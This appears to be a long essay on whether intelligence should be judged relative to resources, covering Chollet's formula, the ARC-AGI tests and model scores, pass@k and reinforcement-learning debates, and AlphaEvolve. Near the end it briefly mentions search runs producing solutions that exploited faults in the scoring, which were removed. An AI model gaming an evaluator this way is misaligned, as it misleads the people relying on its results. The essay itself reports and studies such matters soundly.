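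One commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* suggests a general test for whether something is a resource, which is whether spending it on one goal leaves less of it for others. This helps explain why searching with volunteers' idle computers doesn't seem very wasteful, since those computers had little else to do. But under this test, the same search would become wasteful if the volunteers found a better use for their machines, so efficiency in this sense depends on more than the system itself.

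The same commenter concludes that it makes no sense to judge how efficiently an agent pursues its ultimate goal. Saving resources is useful only if the agent can use them for another goal. A machine whose only goal was to break one code would have no reason to spare any computers. It would still have reason to avoid slow methods that made success less likely.

### The supercomputer and the phone

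Dividing results by resources also conflicts with ordinary judgements. Suppose a supercomputer reasons as well as a nine-year-old, while a phone reasons as well as an eight-year-old and uses a thousandth of the computing power. Most people would call the supercomputer more intelligent and the phone more efficient. They would likewise call a moped more fuel-efficient than a lorry, but not more powerful.

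The supercomputer solves problems that the phone can't, but a defender of the ratio could still call the phone's program more intelligent because it would probably beat the supercomputer's program if both ran on the supercomputer. This would be a good reason to prefer the phone's program, but it is only a prediction, and some programs hardly improve with more resources. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggests that the ability to use extra resources may itself be part of intelligence. Even if the prediction is right, it is about what the phone's program could do on a different machine.

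The partial ordering doesn't rank the phone above the supercomputer, because the two systems don't have equal resources. But it doesn't rank the supercomputer higher either, so it fails to explain a judgement that seems easy.

The judgement does depend on the supercomputer answering within a reasonable time. If it took a thousand years to reply to each question, people would be much less willing to compare it to a nine-year-old. This suggests that resources often matter as a limit. Intelligence tests work this way, as Wang's point about time limits implies. A child has an hour to finish, and the examiner doesn't divide her score by the energy her brain used. Under such a definition, a system that uses more resources is no less intelligent unless it exceeds the limit.

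Someone has to choose the limit, which is a problem in itself, but Smith's work shows that a definition without one can rate an impractical algorithm highly. He holds that a system is more intelligent the more problems it makes progress on and the faster it does so. He then describes an algorithm that is eventually about as intelligent as any other in every respect. Like Levin's universal search, it does very well if we consider only how its running time grows in the long run, but the obvious versions are too slow to be useful in practice because of "enormous constants of inefficiency".

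### A wasteful system that outperforms everyone

If a system beat every human at every intellectual task, but only by running an enormous number of trials, dividing its results by its trials could place it far below a child. That seems like a reason to reject the ratio. Yudkowsky also has reason to reject it here, because he thinks a good definition should recognise very high intelligence in anything that can invent advanced technology and enclose a star to collect its energy. A system might do all this and still get very few bits from each trial.

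Under a definition that limits resources, the system would be superintelligent if it stayed within the limit. If the limit is a day per answer, the system meets it by answering in an hour, even if that takes trillions of trials, but not by answering perfectly after a century.

Under Wang's definition, a system that works through a fixed list of possibilities would not be intelligent at all, however well it performed. A system that learned from its trials could be more intelligent than people if it adapted faster or handled more kinds of experience. Wang thinks such machines could solve some problems better than humans can, but would still follow principles that people understand. He concludes that his definition excludes a superintelligence entirely beyond human comprehension.

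The partial ordering suggests comparing the system instead with people who have the same resources. The comparison has to exclude people running a copy of the system, because otherwise no machine could beat them. The code-breaking program does badly here, because a competent programmer with the same computers could write an equally good one in an afternoon. If nobody could write anything nearly as good as the broad system, even with all its computers, its results would be evidence of much more than the amount of computing it used.

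Measuring resources in money can make the test harder to pass. Suppose the system uses $1 billion of computing for each answer. The same sum would pay 5,000 researchers $200,000 each for a year. If they would usually find a better answer, the system outperforms every individual human but not a team that costs the same. If computing became a thousand times cheaper, each answer would cost $1 million. That would pay only five researchers, and the system might well beat them. By this measure the system would have become more intelligent, even though its program and the number of operations it uses per answer had not changed.

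## Learning from little experience: Chollet's definition and the ARC tests

People often judge intelligence by how little experience someone needs to learn something. If two children play chess equally well, but one has played 20 games and the other 2,000, the first seems more intelligent. The AI researcher François Chollet built on this idea in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), where he defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks.

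Chollet separates a skill from the system that acquires it. If a program trains a neural network to play a game, he calls the training program the "intelligent system" and the finished network a "skill program". Developers can give a machine almost any skill by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice, so he thinks skill alone shows little intelligence.

### The formula

For a single task, the core of Chollet's formula is

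generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

All three quantities are fractions of the length, in bits, of the shortest program that does well enough at the task. Priors are the part of this program the system effectively has at the start. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives during training. Generalisation difficulty is the part that would still be missing given both the original system and the shortest program that handles the training cases perfectly. If that second program also handles new cases well enough, the difficulty is zero.

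Suppose the shortest good program is 1,000 bits long. A system starts with 200 of those bits and gets 300 more from training, which leaves 500 missing. Its score is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. A slower learner that must receive the same 300 bits twice scores 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.625, even if it ends up equally skilled.

The full formula is

I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

GD, P and E stand for generalisation difficulty, priors and experience, θ is the level of skill required, and ω is the value of reaching it. The sum covers every course of training C that leads to that level and weights each one by its probability p(C), so a system that learns the task only some of the time scores lower. Someone also has to choose the tasks, and Chollet thinks researchers can meaningfully assess only the range that matters to humans, whereas Legg and Hutter wanted one absolute scale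 for all intelligence.

Under this formula, Block's conversation machine scores about zero, because it has all its replies from the start and nothing is left to generalise. So does the program that already contains the hidden 100-bit string, although it had the best score in bits per test.

The formula also suggests how to count the trials that went into making a system. It measures priors in bits of knowledge, so billions of years of natural selection count only to the extent that they left knowledge in the human brain. Chollet also does not want people's inborn ways of learning to count against them, because he considers these part of the intelligence he is trying to measure.

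### An exhaustive search can score well

Chollet says his formula leaves out computing, time, energy and risk. He lists them as possible additions, but in 2019 he thought efficient use of information was the most useful thing for AI researchers to measure. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, raises the question of what "efficiency" means in the definition. One of its speakers accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence.

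Chollet's formula leaves out computing, and this omission matters a great deal for trial and error. Suppose a system receives three examples of a task and tests every program up to a certain length against them. The tests add no new information about the task, so the system's experience is still only three examples. Its priors are also small, since a routine that lists programs contains almost no knowledge of the task. The formula does not count the number of programs tested.

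But the system must choose well among the programs that fit. If it always takes the shortest, its score is zero, because it can succeed only at tasks with no generalisation difficulty. In Chollet's example, two points on a line are labelled, −0.75 as "false" and 0.15 as "true". One of the shortest rules that fit is "true if the number is above zero", but this rule mislabels −0.1 if the correct label is "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one labels −0.1 correctly.

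An exhaustive search that favors programs of this longer kind could therefore score well on tasks where such programs work. It would get the same score after a trillion internal trials as after ten, provided it had the same priors and experience and reached equally good solutions. Chollet's definition thus allows brute force, though it rules out a machine that has the answers beforehand.

### Brute force on the first ARC test

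Chollet's paper also introduced a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as general as human intelligence.) Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The tasks require only knowledge that people are thought to be born with or to acquire very early, for example that objects persist and can be counted.

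The original ARC rules allowed three answers per test grid. This doesn't limit a program's internal search, because it can try a million candidate rules on the example pairs and submit an answer only when one fits.

The winning program in the first public ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the hidden tasks. According to *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), the top two programs both searched for chains of hand-written grid operations. The second-placed program used 50 operations and a genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates its better candidates. The winner wrote that he didn't feel his solution brought us closer to AGI.

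Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, report that 49 per cent of the hidden tasks that year were solved by at least one team, mostly with variations of brute-force program search. They conclude that ARC-AGI-1 might reward computing power instead of efficient reasoning.

In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt used a much better proposer, the language model GPT-4o. He had it write 2,048 programs for each task and checked them against the example pairs. This method scored 43 per cent, while GPT-4o answering directly scored 9 per cent on the public tasks and 5 per cent on a set of private ones. ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet started with Mike Knoop, reported in *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that Greenblatt's accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of programs doubled. ARC Prize estimated that beating the test this way would take over 100 million programs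 per task.

ARC Prize's reaction closely resembles the three-line argument. The organization said that a system that finally reaches the right answer may seem intelligent, "but not if it needs 100 guesses first". It added that people see a handful of possible solutions and check those. This is a reasonable view of intelligence, but it doesn't follow from Chollet's 2019 formula, which would leave out Greenblatt's 2,048 guesses and include the relevant knowledge GPT-4o had gained from training.

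### o3 at two prices

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives its results on 100 semi-private tasks at two settings:

| Samples per task | Score | Estimated cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | $26 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |

The second setting used about 172 times as much computing power and scored 11.8 percentage points higher, a gain of about 1.6 points for each doubling of computing power. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per task.

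The costs are very uncertain because OpenAI had not set a price for the model. Chollet and colleagues estimated $200 and $20,000 per task. In *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, Willison (2024) quoted a cost of $6,677 for a run on the 400 public tasks. ARC Prize later raised the estimate for the same run tenfold, to $66,772.

Chollet wrote that these results "aren't just the result of applying brute force compute", and called o3 a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks. He argued that giving GPT-4 more computing power could not have produced them. Greenblatt had raised GPT-4o's score a lot by doing roughly that, but his result was still far below what o3 achieved with only six samples. Chollet guessed that o3 searched through possible chains of reasoning, guided by what it had learned. If so, o3 works by trial and error, and Chollet was praising the quality of what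 it proposes to try.

Chollet still didn't consider o3 AGI, because it failed some tasks that were very easy for people. He said AGI would be here when nobody could make tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. OpenAI had also trained the model on 75 per cent of the public training tasks, and ARC Prize didn't know how much this had helped.

### Making search harder

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 to make the test "less brute-forcible". The format is the same, but the tasks combine several rules, require steps that depend on earlier steps, or use symbols whose meaning the test-taker has to work out from the examples.

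Combining rules makes tasks harder to solve by search because the number of possible chains of operations grows so fast with their length. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on the tests, says that most ARC-AGI-1 tasks need only one or two reasoning steps. With 50 grid operations, there are 2,500 chains of two but 39 trillion chains of eight. The survey adds that ARC-AGI-2 has more wrong solutions that look plausible, so solutions are harder to test as well as to propose.

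By May 2025, the brute-force program that had won in 2020 scored 17 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 1.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. The publicly released o3, at its medium setting, fell from 53 to 3 per cent, so the new tasks were harder for other methods too. Ordinary people could still solve them, since at least two human testers solved each one.

Later models made clear progress on ARC-AGI-2, but ARC Prize suspected that training on similar tasks had contributed. A company can have a model generate such tasks, solve them, check the solutions and train on the correct ones, and repeat this millions of times. As evidence, ARC Prize pointed to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used the correct number codes for ARC's colours in its reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned them. This shows that the model had seen ARC data, but not how much the data helped.

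### Games without instructions

The third test, which ARC Prize describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of small computer games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player has to discover what the actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. There are 25 public games and 110 private ones, and ARC Prize uses half of the private games to test commercial models.

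The designers built the levels so that random play should solve one no more than once in 10,000 tries, but they allowed easier first levels that teach the player how the game works.

More systematic exploration could still succeed with enough actions, so the scoring rule matters. A 2025 preview ranked systems by the number of levels they completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that a system could take up to 96,000 steps in a game. The final version makes the number of actions central to the score, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) treats efficiency in actions as efficiency in learning.

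The score for a level is

(human actions / AI actions)²

An AI that needs twice as many actions as people to finish a level therefore scores 25 per cent, and one that doesn't finish scores zero. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on.

Here is an invented example with five levels:

| Level | Human actions | AI actions | Level score | Weight | Contribution |
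|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1/15 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 2/15 | 3.3% |
| 3 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 3/15 | 12.8% |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 4/15 | 6.7% |
| 5 | 40 | Not finished | 0% | 5/15 | 0% |

The AI scores about 29.5 per cent for the game, although it finished four of the five levels. The overall result is the average over all games. ARC Prize stops a run after five times as many actions as people need, so a system that finished every level just before the limit would score only about 4 per cent.

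An AI can also score up to 115 per cent on a level by using fewer actions than people, according to *VISTA* (2026). But its score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels it finished, so an AI that finished four levels out of five would score at most 66.7 per cent, however few actions it used.

ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game. The human figure for each level is roughly the median number of actions taken by those who finished it. This standard is somewhat demanding because it excludes people who gave up or got stuck. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people finished each game, not that a typical person can finish them all.

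### From 0.5 to 62.7 per cent

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, no leading model reached 1 per cent. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the original scoring rule gave no extra credit for beating people. In the April revision of ARC Prize's paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at release, 0.50 per cent, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 0.40 per cent.

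These low scores didn't prove that the models couldn't discover rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five text games that copy the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games as closely as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro finished every level of all five. Converting the games to text removed some of the spatial reasoning, which may have made them easier, but part of the difficulty of the originals was probably visual.

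The next models that ARC Prize tested still scored low. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game.

### The dispute over harnesses

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the software compacts long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. Astra's results on the same 55 private games differed greatly:

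| Reasoning setting | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

OpenAI had already argued, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the Standard harness held its models back. It reported that retained reasoning and compaction had tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With these settings, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on ARC Prize's leaderboard got past the first.

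TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the many reports that compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. It also reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning on the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning on the Standard harness.

That is a good objection to the comparison with Sol, but a weaker objection to the 99.9 per cent itself. ARC Prize had good reason to distrust harnesses that people design for particular games. For example, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game, but on another the model scored 0 with or without it. The Provider Adapter is different because it supplies memory and compaction, which are useful for many kinds of work and contain no strategy for these games.

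The human players could also remember what they had thought on earlier levels, so the Provider Adapter is probably fairer for comparing Astra with people, while the Standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies. ARC Prize now reports results from both and labels them separately.

Developers of other harnesses report even higher scores. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports almost full marks for Claude Opus 5 with the Strands harness, compared with the model's official 30.16 per cent. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where researchers submit their own results, a system called Tycho is listed with a score of 100 per cent on the public games, at a cost of $2,986. ARC Prize warns against treating such results as progress towards AGI, because the public games are easier and developers can study them in advance. A program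 that replays recorded human moves also scores 100 per cent on these games.

### Why ARC Prize did not call it general intelligence

On the Provider Adapter at its maximum setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI systems to keep needing more exploration than people, even in games the systems solved. ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, says in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that the model effectively reached human parity on the benchmark.

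ARC Prize still didn't claim that Astra was AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. It had said at the launch that a full score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules, clear goals and a narrow format, while real life is often much messier. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves.

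This caution is reasonable, because a system can learn small games from very little experience and still fail to learn how to run a company or comfort a child. For the same reason, a full score is far from showing superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

### What a high score rules out

Astra's high score is good evidence that it didn't succeed by brute force within the game itself. A player that kept pressing keys until something worked would lose most of its points or reach the action limit, so Astra must have chosen most of its actions well.

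ARC Prize's scoring doesn't rule out brute force inside the computer, because it counts only actions that affect the game, not reasoning, tool use or attempts that a system makes internally. A system could learn the rules from 20 actions, simulate a billion ways of continuing, and then play the best one. It would need an accurate model of the game, so it couldn't rely on blind trial and error throughout, but its search within that model could be as crude as trying every possible move.

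Astra used this kind of search in a separate test where it could write and run code. It wrote its own tools for each game, including search algorithms and planners. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a pathfinding program, then added others for fighting and for predicting the guards' movements. It also checked its predictions against what happened in the game. Someone watching only the moves could not tell how many paths those programs had rejected.

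Judging by its cost, Astra used a lot of computing even without these tools. Its 99.9 per cent run cost about $342 per game, roughly 27 times the $12.78, before bonuses, that ARC Prize paid a person to attempt one. ARC Prize also estimated the energy a human brain uses per game, which would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. But that figure leaves out everything else a person needs to live, and the $342 price may include profit, so neither comparison measures computing directly.

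A high score doesn't rule out heavy training beforehand either. The private games are deliberately different from the public ones, and ARC Prize tries to test only systems that nobody has specially prepared. But a company could train a model on thousands of invented games of the same general type. ARC Prize doesn't suggest that OpenAI did this with Astra, but nobody could tell from the number of actions alone.

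In Chollet's formula, any relevant knowledge from such training would count as priors, but, as with universal intelligence, nobody can calculate the figure exactly. The test can limit the knowledge its games require, but not the knowledge a system already has. CompressARC, a program by Isaac Liao and colleagues, is at the other extreme because it trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve. ARC Prize reports that it solves about 20 to 34 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 without any earlier training or outside data. That is far below o3's score, but on the tasks that both can solve, CompressARC might well count as the more intelligent of the two under Chollet's definition.

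## AI systems that solve problems by making many attempts

A search can succeed because it proposes good candidates or because it makes many attempts. Most AI systems rely on both, but the proportions vary widely, for example among chess programs.

When Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, it could examine about 200 million positions per second. AlphaZero, which DeepMind described in full in 2018, examined about 60,000 per second and was a far stronger player. It played 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the best conventional chess programs, which examined about 60 million positions per second. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

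AlphaZero needed to examine fewer positions because its neural network identified promising moves and estimated who was winning. The network therefore improved both how AlphaZero proposed moves and how it tested them. AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and learned strategy by playing about 44 million games against itself.

AlphaZero still relied on trial and error, but it did most of its trials in training, before the match. During training, it examined about 800 positions for each move. If a game lasts 100 moves, counting both players, its training games add up to about 3.5 trillion positions, which Deep Blue could have examined in about five hours. This doesn't show that AlphaZero used less computing, because it did far more calculation for each position. But Deep Blue would not have improved at chess by examining those positions, because it didn't learn from its searches.

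In *The Bitter Lesson*, the AI researcher Rich Sutton (2019) argues that methods which make good use of growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Building in knowledge helps at first, he says, but later holds progress back. He identifies search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. Sutton recalls that Deep Blue's victory dismayed many chess researchers, who called its method "brute force" and complained that it was not a general strategy and not how people played.

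The complaint that search is not how people play assumes that intelligence is defined by process, and Sutton has good evidence that this complaint is a poor guide to what works. The complaint that search is not a general method was more reasonable, because Go has far more possible moves per turn than chess, and programs beat the best professionals only when they combined search with learning. Sutton's examples therefore support that combination better than they support search alone. He is also arguing about which research succeeds, so someone could accept his argument and still deny that Deep Blue was intelligent.

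### Asking the same question many times

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. In repeated sampling, researchers ask the question many times and keep any answer that passes a test. They measure success with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, made up to 10,000 attempts at each problem. Their title refers to the monkeys who type at random until they produce Shakespeare. If c of n attempts at a problem are correct, the estimate of pass@k for that problem is

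1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With two correct attempts out of ten, for example, there are 120 ways to choose three attempts, and 56 of them miss both correct ones. Pass@3 is therefore 1 − 56/120, or about 53 per cent.

Some of their results were dramatic:

| Model | Type of problem | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | Faults in real software | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
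| Gemma-2B | Programming contests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| Pythia-160M | Mathematics | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |
| Eight Pythia models | Programming contests | 0% | 0% (10,000 attempts) |

With 250 attempts per fault, DeepSeek's model beat the best single-attempt system of the time, which repaired 43 per cent of the faults. Repeated sampling could also save money. DeepSeek's model repaired 29.6 per cent with five attempts per fault, for about $11 in total, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired 26.7 per cent with one attempt per fault, for $51.

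Brown and colleagues found that the gains often follow the curve log(c) ≈ ak^b, where k is the number of attempts, c is the share of problems solved by at least one of them (pass@k), and a and b depend on the model and the task. Fitting this curve to DeepSeek's two figures suggests that 1,000 attempts would solve about 65 per cent of the problems, although the researchers stopped at 250.

Most of the optimisation power behind these results came from the proposer rather than from the number of attempts. Suppose that only one line of 50 characters would repair a program. Random typing on a keyboard with 95 keys would have about one chance in 10^99 of producing that line, so finding it takes about 328 bits of optimisation power. Making 250 attempts instead of one contributes only about eight of those bits, because each doubling of the number of attempts adds one. Other lines might also repair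 the program, but probably not enough of them to change the comparison much. Even so, the extra attempts more than tripled the number of problems that DeepSeek's model solved.

Making many attempts may not help if the model proposing solutions is too weak. The Pythia models solved no programming contest problems in 10,000 attempts, perhaps because they had seen too little code in training. They did better at mathematics, but some of those successes were probably lucky guesses, since the answers are often small numbers.

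### Does training add ability or save attempts?

Developers also use repeated attempts to improve the model that proposes solutions. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts each training problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. GRPO, a common version, scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, their rewards don't differ, so the model learns nothing from them.

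Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained by reinforcement learning with their base models. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them, usually within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model was about nine percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

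An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose a base model has a 10 per cent chance of solving problem A on each attempt and a 1 per cent chance of solving problem B. Training raises its chance on A to 90 per cent but reduces its chance on B to zero. Pass@1 rises from 5.5 to 45 per cent, while pass@256 falls from 96 to 50 per cent.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning helps models find solutions that were already within their reach, but doesn't add new kinds of reasoning. By contrast, a small model trained on a stronger model's written solutions clearly outperformed its base model, however many attempts both made. If they are right, reinforcement learning mainly helps a model solve in one attempt problems that previously took it many, which still makes it a better proposer.

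Other researchers disagreed. Mingjie Liu and colleagues suspected that earlier training had been too short and too narrow for real exploration, and they trained a model called ProRL for longer than usual. The ProRL team reported new patterns of reasoning but also some loss in pass@k, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

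Wen and colleagues object that pass@k counts right answers even when the reasoning behind them is bad. They used another language model to check the reasoning, and counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. The trained model then did better than the original model on two sets of competition problems, at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Training brought no improvement on another test, which included many physics problems.

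Lucky guesses surely explain some of the base models' successes in mathematics, but Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming, where it is very hard to guess a program that passes every test. They also read a base model's successful attempts at the 25 hardest problems it solved in a set of school mathematics problems, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. Wen and colleagues' checker is a language model that makes mistakes, although they ran it several times on each solution and checked some of its results by hand.

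A later study, *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026), gives reason to doubt part of the original evidence. Yang tested nine trained models with the usual limits on answer length. Only one showed statistically convincing evidence of leading with few attempts and falling behind with many, and that evidence disappeared after a correction for the number of comparisons.

The limits on answer length distorted the results. Base models tend to write longer answers, so a tight limit cuts off more of their answers, which are then marked wrong. In one pair of models tested on the same 1,000 problems, the base model did not overtake the other model at a limit of 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words). It seemed to at 16,000 and clearly did at 32,000.

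With the longest limit and 1,060 new problems, ProRL and another small trained model fell behind their base model at somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts. Two larger models showed no clear loss. Yang traced the losses to 2 or 3 per cent of the problems, on which the trained models kept repeating the same wrong answer. For example, the base model solved each of two problems in 14 of 128 attempts. ProRL solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and never solved the other.

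Reinforcement learning can also help a model solve additional problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that some problems that had gone unsolved in 256 attempts became solvable during training, although losses on other problems increasingly offset the gain.

Trained models may also still be able to use some of the base model's approaches that they appear to have lost. According to *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026), trained models stop producing some of the base model's first steps, but they often finished the solution when researchers supplied those steps. They succeeded in 85 per cent of cases on one set of problems and 71 per cent on another. Models still failed most of the problems they could no longer solve at all, even when given a long, correct beginning.

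The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of Yue and colleagues' claim. This kind of training mostly reduces the number of attempts a model needs to solve a problem, but the trained model sometimes stops solving problems that the base model solved only rarely. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that repeated attempts are most useful on these rarely solved problems.

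### AlphaEvolve

Repeated sampling starts again from nothing each time. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, builds on its best attempts. A user describes the problem and supplies a simple starting program, along with an evaluator that scores candidates. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, the system then repeats four steps:

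1. It selects programs from a database of earlier attempts.
2. A language model reads them and proposes changes to the code.
3. The system runs each new program, and the evaluator scores it.
4. The best working programs go into the database.

The selection also preserves some variety, so that the database does not fill up with many versions of one idea. The process resembles natural selection, but the changes are far from random, because a language model can read a program and change the part that seems to be slowing it down.

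The best-known result from DeepMind's AlphaEvolve was a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. DeepMind also reported that AlphaEvolve had found a better rule for assigning jobs to Google's computers, which recovered about 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources.

DeepMind tested which parts of the system mattered by removing them one at a time on two mathematical tasks. The results got worse when it removed the evolutionary steps, left detailed information out of the language model's instructions, or used only a small language model. This suggests that both the language model that proposes solutions and the process of building on good attempts matter, at least for those tasks.

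Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). It matched the best known results on most of them and improved on several. The programs it evolved were often search programs themselves, so one proposal from the language model could start an enormous number of trials that each took little computation. In these cases, the system combined very selective proposals from the language model with something close to brute-force search by the programs.

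People also contributed a lot. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding the goals and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Their role was much like that of the biologists who chose conditions in which a slight ability to use citrate would make a difference.

### Evolution against independent attempts

Recent comparisons give less reason than the tomato example does to expect a system like AlphaEvolve to easily beat repeated sampling with the same language model. In the tomato example, ten rounds of selection achieved far more than one large round.

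*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared several evolutionary systems with two simple alternatives, independent sampling and a version that makes its attempts in sequence. It tested them in four areas, including mathematical bounds and machine learning competitions. In each area, at least one of the simple methods matched or outperformed an evolutionary system with the same budget.

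The choice of budget affects how search methods compare. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 600 runs and found that evolution used about six times as much computing as independent sampling when both were allowed the same number of proposals. One likely reason is that the model must read earlier programs before making an evolutionary proposal.

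Oved and colleagues then gave independent sampling six times as many attempts, and removed solutions that exploited faults in the scoring. Evolution was ahead by 5 per cent or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. In the other three, all on the same task, it was still ahead by 23 to 28 per cent.

*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) reports better results for evolution on programs that help manage mobile networks. With 64 proposals per run, evolution kept finding improvements, while independent prompting gained little after its first few attempts. But this comparison measured effort by the number of proposals, so evolution may again have used more computing.

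Even a fair comparison of methods at one budget may not hold at another. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), Oved and colleagues varied the number of fresh starts and the length of each run. On one task, the method that looked worst with a single start was best with forty.

Building on earlier attempts may still be useful despite these results. They probably arose because a good language model often proposes something good at the start, which leaves less for selection to add. Variation in tomatoes or bacteria is random, so natural selection has to accumulate almost every improvement.

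### Attempts at 68 unsolved problems

Unsolved problems are a harder test because their answers cannot be in a model's training data. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and in September 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published a set of 68 of them that were still unsolved in August. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, selected the 68 for their difficulty and importance.

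Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models. Each made one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none.

Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different software. Counting all its attempts, Astra solved five problems at least once:

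| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
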